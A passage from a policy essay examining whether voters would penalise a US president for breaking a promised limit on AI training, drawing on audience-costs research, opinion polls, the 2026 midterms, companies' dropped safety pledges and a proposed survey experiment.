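| Lincoln | Yes | No polls | Yes, after early defeats | Party lost House seats in 1862; he won in 1864 |
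| Wilson | Yes | No polls, but Congress strongly agreed | The war was won | Party lost Congress in 1918 |
| Roosevelt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Party lost House seats in 1942; he won in 1944 |
| Kennedy | Yes | Yes | The tests went ahead, and a treaty followed | Approval stayed high |
| Johnson | Partly | Yes | No | Did not run in 1968 |
| Bush | There was no rival | No, above all in his own party | The deficit was still rising in 1992 | Lost in 1992 |

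The two presidents who did worst, Johnson and Bush, had the weakest excuses, and their policies had also disappointed people by the time voters could judge them. The presidents who did well could blame a rival and had either a popular policy or a successful one. This pattern fits audience costs theory if voters accept good excuses, but it would also appear if voters ignored promises altogether and judged presidents by results.

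It is impossible to tell from these six cases which explanation is right, or to isolate the effect of the broken promise, because none can be compared with a matching president who did the same thing without having promised otherwise. The list also includes only presidents who went ahead. Eisenhower had declared himself free to test in 1960, when more people in at least one state opposed testing than wanted it, but he kept the moratorium. If fear of voters helped hold him back, his case is an example of the selection effect.

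Chinese officials would fear most that the United States would break an AI limit to get ahead while China was still keeping to it. None of the six presidents broke a promise in this way. Khrushchev came closest in 1961, but he did not have to face voters.

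## What do voters want on AI, and have broken AI pledges been punished?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, but most also want the United States to stay ahead of China. A president who broke an AI limit to get ahead would be acting against the first view but in line with the second. Polls are better evidence of how common these views are than of audience costs, because someone can want a limit and still not turn against a president who breaks it.

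### Slower, but ahead of China

Three recent American surveys asked about both. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. Labow (2026) summarises the poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives more of the results. A week earlier, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research institute RAND.

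| Survey | Slowing or overseeing AI | China and American leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Labow, September 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly; about 80% call human control extremely or very important | Slightly under half call competing with China extremely or very important |
| CBS News, September 2026 | People want to slow AI down, but very few would stop it | Most say the US must develop AI faster than China |
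| Sargent and colleagues, spring 2025 | 78% rate the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10 | 72% rate the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10 |

Differences in wording may explain most of the apparent disagreement about China between the two September polls. Someone who thinks competing with China is only somewhat important would not be counted in the Associated Press poll as rating it highly important, but might still agree that the United States should be faster. Respondents to the Associated Press poll also rated competition alongside goals such as protecting workers, which about 8 in 10 considered highly important.

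In the RAND survey, 78 and 72 percent add up to 150, so at least half of respondents must have rated both oversight and American leadership 6 or higher. These goals don't necessarily conflict, because the United States could slow down without losing its lead if China also kept to an AI limit. People would have to choose between them only if one country held back and the other didn't. RAND didn't ask respondents how much of America's lead they would give up for better oversight.

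Sargent and colleagues also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who did choose an institution, more than half preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. People who attached more importance to oversight were more likely to choose the multinational partnership. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards the US government or private firms. If a president broke a limit and said that China had left him no choice, these voters would probably be the easiest to win over.

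In the Associated Press poll, 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were more likely to care about competing with China. A Republican president's supporters would therefore be less likely to mind a broken promise to limit AI than a Democratic president's would. This difference matters if most of the penalty for a broken promise comes from a politician's own party, as Bonilla's experiments on domestic promises suggest.

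### When people hear the case against restraint

A president who broke a limit would argue that restraint had become dangerous. A survey can test support for restraint against that argument by presenting it before asking people's opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation does this by showing respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, all reviewed by experts from both sides. It surveyed 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025.

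The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79 percent of respondents wanted AI programs to have to pass a government test before they can be used to make important decisions about people's lives, in areas such as hiring and health care. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent had found the arguments against regulating these programs convincing, including that too much caution would hurt innovation, but they found the arguments in favour even more convincing.

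The same people considered something closer to a restraint promise, a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. An international agency would enforce the ban. Respondents read that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. Between 60 and 64 percent found each argument against the treaty convincing, yet 74 percent wanted the United States to work towards it, with no significant difference between the parties. So for each opposing argument, at least a third of the sample must have found it convincing and still supported the treaty.

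That is fairly good evidence that support for restraint can survive an argument about falling behind, but weaker evidence about how voters would react to a real breach. The respondents read a general warning in a balanced briefing, while voters would hear a specific one from their president, perhaps with new intelligence about China. Support had also slipped from 81 percent in March 2024. The sample came from opt-in online panels with a response rate of 7.9 percent, so the respondents may have been unusually willing to think a policy through.

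In an older experiment, described in GovAI's 2019 *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers asked Americans whether their country should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made an arms race worse. They also asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answer to one question barely predicted their answer to the other.

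Some respondents had first read a short news article. One article, which quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. An article quoting a security official who wanted to stay ahead of China did little to change people's views. An article in which the physicist Stephen Hawking warned about war and appealed to common humanity also had little effect, so it's hard to know why the Musk article worked. The experiment is too old to indicate what Americans think now, but it suggests that many people hadn't considered how the two policies might conflict.

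### Military AI and the fear of falling behind

The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military operations fits public opinion in both China and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including these two. The polling company Ipsos carried it out in January 2026, after the researchers had registered their hypotheses.

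Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set, one system only advised people, one acted under human control, and one acted on its own. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Respondents did not reject military AI in general, but in every country they were least willing to accept fully autonomous lethal force.

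Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some of these people see military AI as a strategic necessity, presumably because they think a dangerous technology is worse in someone else's hands. If so, a president who argued for an AI limit by warning of AI's dangers might persuade some voters that their own country needed it first. However, the survey measured only an association, and its questions concerned military use of AI, not how large a model a laboratory may train.

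### Did AI decide any votes in the 2026 midterms?

Polls of voters in the November elections appear to give very different answers. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that they were a major factor for more than half of voters. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "the bottom option" in what drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

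This is probably because voters can call many issues major factors but can have only one main reason for their vote. According to CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to choose the most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. AI seems to have mattered to many voters without being the main issue for most of them, so a broken AI limit would have to compete for their attention with concerns such as the cost of living.

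Local ballots showed more clearly what people wanted. Voters decided 41 measures on data centres and related developments, and opponents of development won 40. By Mills's count, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions.

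However, many people who vote against a data centre aren't thinking about AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, describes their August poll of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed having data centres built in their communities. When asked to explain, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the price of electricity and water. Only 13 percent mentioned distrust of AI or its industry. Some of these opponents might not support a limit on AI, since it would not fix local problems such as noise.

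Voters also did not always vote according to their views on AI. The CBS exit poll found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates, even though Trump was the centres' most prominent supporter. Some of those candidates had already distanced themselves from him on the issue, so their voters had less to punish them for. The August poll gives more support to the theory that voters act on such views. People who opposed data centres were more likely to say they would vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already turned against Trump for other reasons may also have turned against an industry close to him.

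To punish a president over AI, voters also need an alternative they trust more on the issue. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

Campaign spending does not establish how much voters cared about AI. Public First, a group that supports stricter regulation and gets some of its money from the AI company Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups largely stopped supporting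 candidates directly after the primaries.

### A governor's pause on data centres

One elected politician did make a promise during the campaign that resembled a promise of AI restraint. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause was "in name only", promised a moratorium of her own, and beat him in November.

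This looks like what audience costs theory predicts. A watchdog noticed the breach, an opponent publicised it, and the governor lost. But Democrats won almost every statewide race in Texas, so Abbott might well have lost even if the state had never issued another permit. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now leads an AI safety group, thought an earlier and stronger stand might have helped Abbott but doubted he would have won, given the size of his defeat. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, also grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and won another term.

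Some voters who did hold the permits against Abbott may have minded that he hadn't kept his word, while others may have wanted fewer data centres and trusted Hinojosa to limit them, which is a policy preference. The state's reaction is at least a small sign that officials wanted to keep the promise once someone had shown they were breaking it.

### Companies that dropped their pledges

The clearest examples of abandoned promises of AI restraint come from companies. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. In February 2025 it removed that pledge. Two senior executives defended the new principles by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. A president would use a similar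 excuse.

Some employees objected. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 people at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were trying to join a union in London, partly because of the decision. They had other grievances, including Google's business with the Israeli military. The share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7 percent the day after the change, but Alphabet had just reported disappointing cloud sales and announced much higher spending, which could explain the fall on their own.

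Anthropic had made a promise closer to an AI limit. It had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so it was no longer bound to hold back in a close race, when a promise of restraint is most needed.

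Customers did not desert Anthropic. In August, Reuters cited a source who put its annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, though revenue figures can't show whether the company would have grown faster if it had kept the pledge. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over the limits it wanted on military uses of its systems, so customers who cared about restraint had reason both to admire it and to complain. Advocates of AI safety, who might have been expected to mind most, were still willing to work with the company's money through Public First.

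Both companies changed their policies openly. Neither was caught secretly doing what it had ruled out, so the muted reaction is weak evidence of how people would treat a company that had lied. It is more relevant to a president who announced that a limit no longer applied.

Employees can impose a penalty much faster than customers seem to. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million. After the group helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a congressional primary, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped the second donation. He had not broken a pledge, but the case shows that staff can make an AI executive change course. Employees know what their company is doing, can easily talk to each other and are expensive to replace. In these ways they resemble the party insiders in Weeks's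 account of autocracies more than they resemble voters.

Customers are in a different position from voters. A business that pays for an AI model wants the best one it can get, so it may benefit directly when the laboratory stops holding back. If it leaves in protest, it has to bear the cost of switching and may end up with a company that never promised restraint. A voter can disapprove of a president without giving anything up, but has to wait for an election to act on it, whereas customers can leave at any time. The lack of a visible backlash against Google and Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to how an electorate would behave, and it might make voters look more forgiving than they are.

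AI companies made new promises on September 29, 2026, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits training. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". If a company broke it, Trump might have little approval left to lose, because 67 percent of Americans already disapproved of his handling of AI in the poll that ended the day before he signed.

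## Would voters punish a defection that brought decisive AI advantage?

When George H. W. Bush broke his tax pledge, he got a budget deal in return. A president who broke a promise to limit AI might get a lead that China could never close, which is a much larger reward to weigh against any penalty from voters.

### Why the usual reason for keeping agreements fails

Schelling thought rivals often keep agreements because they value the later ones they would lose by cheating. Fearon explained in 1995 why this reasoning fails when a single betrayal can be final. He imagined two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. A country whose rival has gained a decisive advantage is in a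 similar position.

Talks such as the US-China dialogue can clear up misunderstandings, but they would not remove the temptation to defect, which exists even when both sides understand each other perfectly. A promise by the president to use his lead kindly would not help much either. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising country and a declining one might both prefer such a guarantee to a war, yet both know it would be worthless once the rising country was dominant.

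In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell treats a decision to hold back as a shift in power, because it gives the opponent a chance to go first. If that shift is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting, the temptation is too great for any bargain to hold.

Powell was writing about war, but the same calculation applies to an AI race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whichever government breaks the limit first has a 90 percent chance of winning the race, and that racing wastes a fifth of what is at stake through duplicated spending and accidents. Going first is then worth 72 percent of the total (90 percent of the remaining 80). Each government would need at least that much to hold back, so no split could satisfy both. An equal split would hold only if breaking the limit also brought each leader a penalty worth at least 22 percent of the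 total, which would be a large penalty for voters to impose.

If racing would destroy half of what is at stake, going first is worth only 45 percent, and an equal split satisfies both governments even without a penalty. So two governments that both thought the race was extremely dangerous might keep a limit whatever their voters did. A limit is harder to keep when the race looks risky but still worth winning.

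Fearon doubted that the advantage of going first had often been large enough to rule out every peaceful bargain. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not think that someone was bound to attack regardless of circumstances. They had, after all, lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Past peace is less reassuring with AI, because the technology changes so quickly that a few peaceful years with one generation of models are little evidence of what will happen with the next.

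### A rough calculation of the political cost

A president who was thinking of breaking a limit would want to know what it would do to his approval. A rough estimate needs four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that voters find out.
- *g* is the change in approval that comes from the policy itself, which is positive if voters like the larger model and negative if they fear it.
- *i* is the inconsistency cost when the president has no excuse.
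- *j* is the share of that cost that a good justification removes.

The expected change in his approval is then

*q* × [*g* − (1 − *j*) × *i*]

In an experiment by Levy and colleagues, presidents who promised to stay out of a war and then went in incurred a penalty of 12 points, which fell to 2 when they justified the change with new information. That makes *i* 12 and *j* about 0.83. The table assumes that voters are certain to find out. Its last column sets *i* to zero, because *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* repeated the experiment and found no penalty. All the figures are illustrative, since neither survey mentioned AI.

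| Effect of the policy itself (*g*) | No excuse | Voters accept his excuse | Voters don't mind inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters like it (+10) | −2 | +8 | +10 |
| Voters are indifferent (0) | −12 | −2 | 0 |
| Voters dislike it (−10) | −22 | −12 | −10 |

If voters have only an even chance of finding out, every figure halves. A president with no excuse gains approval only if the policy itself adds more than 12 points, while one with a good excuse needs it to add only more than 2.

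The 12-point penalty has a wide margin of error, and with an excuse the true effect could be anything from a 9-point loss to a 6-point gain. Both figures measure approval of one decision, not of the president in general.

The formula also treats the policy and the promise as separate, but they probably affect each other. Chaudoin's trade experiment suggests that people with strong views about a policy care little whether it breaks an agreement, so a large *g* in either direction may come with a smaller *i*. A secret defection could make *i* larger, because voters who would forgive a change of policy might not forgive the lie that hid it.

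### Would the prize be worth it?

The president weighs the approval he would lose against the advantage he would gain. Suppose he would give up as much as 15 points of approval for a decisive advantage, and voters are certain to find out what he does. If he had promised nothing, he would lose 10 points because voters dislike the policy, so he would go ahead. If he had promised to keep the limit and had no excuse for breaking it, he would lose 22 points, so he would hold back.

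But it matters only if the president values the advantage at between 10 and 22 points. Below 10 he would hold back anyway, and above 22 he would still go ahead. If voters accept his excuse, the range shrinks to between 10 and 12. A president who would give up 30 points for the advantage breaks his promise in every row of the table. To stop him, voters would have to dislike the policy itself enough to cost him another 18 points, or 28 if they accepted his excuse.

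The range matters more if the president is unsure of winning, because an audience cost too small to outweigh a certain victory might still outweigh an uncertain one. If a decisive advantage is worth 100 points to him but he thinks he has only a one in five chance of getting it, the gamble is worth 20 points, and a loss of 22 is just enough to deter him.

Fearon gives some good reasons to doubt that AI would bring a decisive advantage. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do that, AGI would have to let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Thousands of steps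 would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The enemy could add decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by countries with vastly larger economies.

If he is right, China could still resist on matters it considered vital, however large the American lead in AI. The United States might still gain a richer economy, better conventional forces and an edge in disputes over less important territory. These gains are valuable, but a president might not risk his party's future for them.

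Other specialists share this view. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck report that participants at an October 2025 conference thought AI was unlikely to prevent nuclear retaliation or suddenly allow total victory. The participants also criticised the idea of an "AGI race" because nobody had defined what winning it would mean. AI has advanced a good deal since then, but Fearon meant his argument to cover even systems far more intelligent than people.

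However, a president could break the limit in the mistaken belief that doing so would bring a decisive advantage. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whether or not they are right.

### Before, after or never

The formula uses a single probability of exposure, but the timing of exposure matters a great deal. If a newspaper reveals the training run while it is still going on, voters learn that the president has broken his word before the run has produced any advantage. The inconsistency cost is then at its largest, and he can offer only a forecast of the benefit. This is also the only time when punishment could change the outcome, because Congress could cut off the money or the president could lose his nerve and stop the run.

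China would find out at the same time, if it didn't know already. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining country attacks early because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to AI and concludes that the risk of war is significant shortly before one country develops superintelligence.

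Powell's model gives some reason to think that nuclear powers would not attack each other. In its simplest version, a country that cares about the long run attacks only if the coming shift in power is large compared with what the war would destroy. If the war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a fall of just over 11 percentage points in the country's chance of winning is enough to make it attack. If the war would destroy half or more, as a nuclear war presumably would, no shift is large enough. Participants at the October 2025 conference also thought strikes on data centres unlikely and worried more about cyberattacks and other sabotage. American voters might blame the president for provoking sabotage, or they might rally behind him against China.

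The president would probably face less punishment if voters learned of the defection only when he announced that the United States had won. He could choose the day, demonstrate what the new model can do, and say that he could not have told Americans without telling China. Success might itself excuse the defection, especially for people who care mainly about competence. Voting against his party also would not restore the limit. We can't estimate how much success would help him from Levy and colleagues' 12 points, because their story left out whether the intervention worked.

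He might also hope that voters never find out. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, consider AI unusually hard to police because its military and civilian uses are often identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. A limit on the size of training runs should be somewhat easier to check. Miles Brundage notes in his chapter that a chip can do only so many operations a second, so inspectors who knew where the most advanced chips were could ask what each large group of them had been doing. A large training run would be harder to hide if there were less computing power that nobody had accounted for, which Brundage calls "dark compute".

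Even without inspectors, a decisive advantage would be hard to keep secret for long. A lead that nobody knows about cannot frighten China into concessions, and people would notice if it transformed the economy or the armed forces. Defections are most likely to stay secret if they fail, or if the president leaves office before anyone uses them.

The table uses invented numbers to compare three times when voters might find out. If they find out early, the leader loses 5 points because they dislike the policy and another 12 because they accept no excuse for the broken promise, for a total loss of 17. If they find out after a success, he gains 10 points because they like the policy and loses only 2 for the broken promise because they accept his excuse, for a net gain of 8.

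| When voters find out | Change in approval | Chance with late exposure more likely | Chance with early exposure more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advantage arrives | −17 | 30% | 60% |
| After it arrives | +8 | 50% | 20% |
| Never | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| **Expected change** | | **−1.1** | **−8.6** |

Voters have an 80 percent chance of finding out in both cases, but the expected penalty is nearly eight times as large when they are likely to find out early. A president who knew the truth would come out eventually could still break the promise if he expected to win first.

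### Why voters might forgive him

Opponents of AI arms control have already made many of the arguments a leader would use to defend breaking a promise of restraint. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement intending to break it, while American courts and officials would make sure the United States complied. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet record on nuclear agreements. They also argue that China is behind in AI and would use a limit to catch up, and that verification would be almost impossible. They advise going as fast as possible.

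A president could use all of this to say that China had cheated, which would raise *j* in the formula, and that the limit had been a bad bargain from the start, which would raise *g*. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can verify compliance, the president would struggle to prove the cheating and opponents would struggle equally to disprove it, so voters would probably believe whichever side they already trusted.

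Dodge and Hochberg's argument applies better to a treaty than to a speech. They expect the United States to comply because its legal system enforces treaties, but that system doesn't enforce promises made on television. If American institutions did rule out cheating, Chinese officials would have a very good reason to trust the United States to keep a treaty it signed. Dodge and Hochberg see this reliability as a handicap because they assume China would not be as reliable.

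A president could also find academic support for moving fast. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the greatest danger is a long period when no country knows how close its rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument would be a poor defence of a secret training run, because secrecy adds to the uncertainty she worries about. But few voters would know that, and the president could truthfully say that experts disagreed about slowing down.

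Party loyalty would also protect him. Suppose 40 percent of voters approve of him, nearly all from his own party. A 12-point drop would mean losing three in ten of his supporters, which is a lot to lose over a broken promise to a rival country.

He may also have little reason to fear the next election if he cannot run again. The punishment would fall on his party's next candidate, who could say that he never made the promise. Powell mentions that one Congress cannot bind another as a reason why political bargains break down, and a president who makes a promise in a speech cannot bind his successor either. For a new president, *i* might be close to zero from his first day in office, as it seems to have been for Kennedy in 1961.

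In the most extreme case, a president with a decisive advantage over China might also have one over his own voters. Fearon remarks that if AGI could confer almost unlimited power, racing to get it first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. He cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a head of state might seize power using AI systems loyal only to him. Fearon thinks speculating about unlimited powers is of little use for making policy. But if a president did seize power in something like this way, angry voters would have no way to punish him.

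### Why they might not

The strongest reason to expect punishment is that the AI itself might frighten voters, even if no promise had been broken. About two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too quickly, and many of them could be frightened to learn that their government had secretly built something more powerful than it had said was safe. In the formula, *g* would be negative, and the president would lose approval even among people who don't care about inconsistency. The promise would make this worse, because he would have explained why larger models were dangerous when he asked for a limit, and his opponents could play the recording.

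An accident would make voters even angrier. Brundage warns that competition pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. This would be especially likely in a secret training run, since few outsiders could test the model. If the model then caused serious harm, the president would have broken his promise and shown that the danger he had warned about was real.

The survey on military AI by Jungherr and colleagues suggested, though, that fear doesn't always favour restraint. The sign of *g* could therefore depend on whether the president's critics or his defenders were more persuasive about which danger was nearer.

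Leaks by insiders could also upset the president's timing. Hundreds of people might know about a large training run, including engineers, security staff and the managers who arrange the electricity. Suppose 200 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of telling a journalist within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks is 87 percent. With 50 people it is 39 percent. In practice their decisions would be correlated, because they would share an employer, secrecy rules and often an opinion of China. That could make silence more likely, but if one of them did talk, others might follow. Insiders are also likely to speak during the run, while they can still hope to stop it, which is when a leak would hurt the president most.

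Even a successful run might bring its benefits too late to help a president politically. Fearon points out that someone with a brilliant design for a weapon still needs factories, trained troops and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. Henry and Shattuck's participants expected AGI to emerge gradually and noted that armed forces are slow to change. A president who broke a promised limit a year before an election might have few visible benefits to show voters during the campaign.

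Not everyone would share in the gains, either. The conference participants thought the country that benefited most from AI would probably be the one that spread it most effectively through its economy and government, and they judged China to be ahead in this. They also warned that uneven economic benefits could cause disruption at home that undermined gains abroad. Someone who lost her job to the winning model might not feel that her country had won. People might also disagree about when the country had won, so the president would have to persuade voters that the lead was decisive while his opponents argued that it was not.

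These doubts about the benefits make defection less attractive to a president who shares them. They also make punishment more likely for one who doesn't, because he will expect a triumph that voters may never see. But they cannot deter a president who is certain of winning, and Chinese officials would worry about that kind of president most.

### How to test it

A brief search found no experiment that tests how voters would react if their country gained an advantage by breaking a promise of AI restraint, though one may exist. Jungherr and colleagues' survey is close in subject, but it covered military uses of AI rather than promises. The method that Tomz used, as did Levy and colleagues, would suit the question.

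All participants would read that China has said it will not train AI models above a certain size. Researchers would then randomly vary three parts of the story.

| Part of the story | Versions |
|---|---|
| What the president said | He promises to keep to the same limit, or he makes no promise |
| What China does | It keeps to the limit, or it exceeds the limit first |
| What the president does | He stays below the limit; he exceeds it and gains no lead; or he exceeds it and gains a lead that China cannot close |

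That makes 12 versions. Respondents would say whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation, whether they approved of him overall, and how they would vote.

Researchers could then estimate most of the formula directly. Among presidents who promised nothing, *g* is the difference in approval between those who exceeded the limit and those who didn't. Among presidents who exceeded it, *i* is the difference in approval between those who had promised not to and those who hadn't. This would measure the inconsistency cost more cleanly than the existing estimate of 12 points. The effect of China cheating first would give a value for *j* that fits AI better than the one based on the military excuse. The experiment could not estimate *q*, which depends on inspectors, journalists and insiders.

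If approval is near 50 percent, an experiment with about 1,100 people reading each version would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points between two groups. Levy and colleagues had about 370 people in each group, which gave them the same chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points. The larger experiment would need about 13,200 people in total, roughly six times as many as theirs.

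The most important test is whether the penalty for breaking the promise is smaller when the president gains a decisive lead. A smaller penalty is harder to detect because the test compares two differences, which involves four groups, each with its own sampling error. With 1,100 people per group, researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 8 points. Combining the versions in which China cheated with those in which it complied would give them 2,200 people per group and let them detect a change of 6 points. A cheaper study could leave out China's conduct, have every president exceed the limit, and put 2,200 people in each of four groups, for a total of 8,800.

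Researchers would also need to test whether it matters when respondents learn each fact. Some could learn of the broken promise, give their opinion, and then learn of the lead, while others learned of both together. If the first group disapproved strongly and then forgave the president, that would support the idea that exposure hurts him most when it comes before the lead. If they stayed angry, winning would excuse him less than it seems to. Researchers could also vary whether the president belonged to the respondent's own party or the other one, though this would double the number of groups.

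The lead itself would be the hardest part of the story to write, because "a lead that China cannot close" is abstract, and respondents might imagine anything from cheaper medicine to the end of the Chinese government. Describing only benefits would encourage people to forgive the president, while describing an immensely powerful machine might frighten them. Researchers should probably try several descriptions and ask respondents what they thought the lead would mean for their own lives.

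## What would make a broken AI promise cost more?

A president who announces an AI limit has some control over how much breaking it would hurt him. He can choose the wording, ask the other party to endorse it, and let somebody else decide whether China has cheated. He can also stake something other than his popularity on it.

### Does vague wording commit a leader?

American officials have long been deliberately unclear about whether they would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that if an enemy used chemical weapons despite such hints of nuclear retaliation, the president might feel he had to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation for honouring commitments.

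Researchers later tested this argument in a survey experiment with 1,001 American adults, who read social media posts by a fictional president about a coming North Korean chemical attack. In one version, he only reported the intelligence. In another, he warned that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options were on the table. In the third, he threatened to use the nuclear arsenal. North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president ordered either a nuclear or a conventional response.

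When a leader made a vague nuclear threat but responded with conventional weapons, respondents approved of him about as much as if he had made no threat. They approved of him significantly less if he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. In a follow-up with 151 people, respondents thought nuclear use almost as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one. The researchers concluded that people understood the hint but did not treat it as binding, though the follow-up was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two threats.

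Part of the penalty for the explicit threat may be a belligerence cost, meaning that some people would dislike a president for threatening nuclear war at all. A promise to limit AI would not provoke that reaction, so precise wording might matter less for it. But the result suggests that a president who promised only to avoid "dangerous AI" could train almost anything without seeming to break his word.

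Stating the exceptions in advance should help too. If the text lists two circumstances in which the United States may exceed the limit, voters can see that a president who relies on a third has broken his promise. If it lists none, voters may assume that any sensible promise has exceptions and let the president add them later.

### An opposition party that has endorsed the limit

*Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) added an opposition party to the usual model of a crisis. The government decides whether to threaten force, the opposition declares whether it agrees, and the rival government watches both. Voters later judge the two parties by the outcome. The opposition supports the threat if it expects a popular success, so that the government can't take all the credit, and objects if it expects an unpopular war, hoping to benefit. Because it has little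 to gain from helping the government bluff, its support is evidence that the threat is real.

Schultz argues in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* that this explains why democracies threaten less often and why other countries resist their threats less. He also looked at 56 cases in which a state tried to deter an attack on a country it was protecting. Democracies generally did better, especially when every major opposition party supported the threat. Oppositions may have supported the threats that were likely to work anyway, but a rival could still learn from their choice. Schultz found some evidence from four British crises between 1899 and 1965 that rival governments followed the opposition's statements and drew conclusions from them.

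An endorsement from the opposition would give Chinese officials some evidence about an AI limit's future, and it would also affect what voters heard after a breach. The opposition could accuse the president of breaking a promise it had supported, which is more persuasive than an attack from a party that had always called the limit foolish. But it might instead decide that the breach was popular and endorse that too, much as leading politicians of both parties supported Kennedy's return to nuclear testing.

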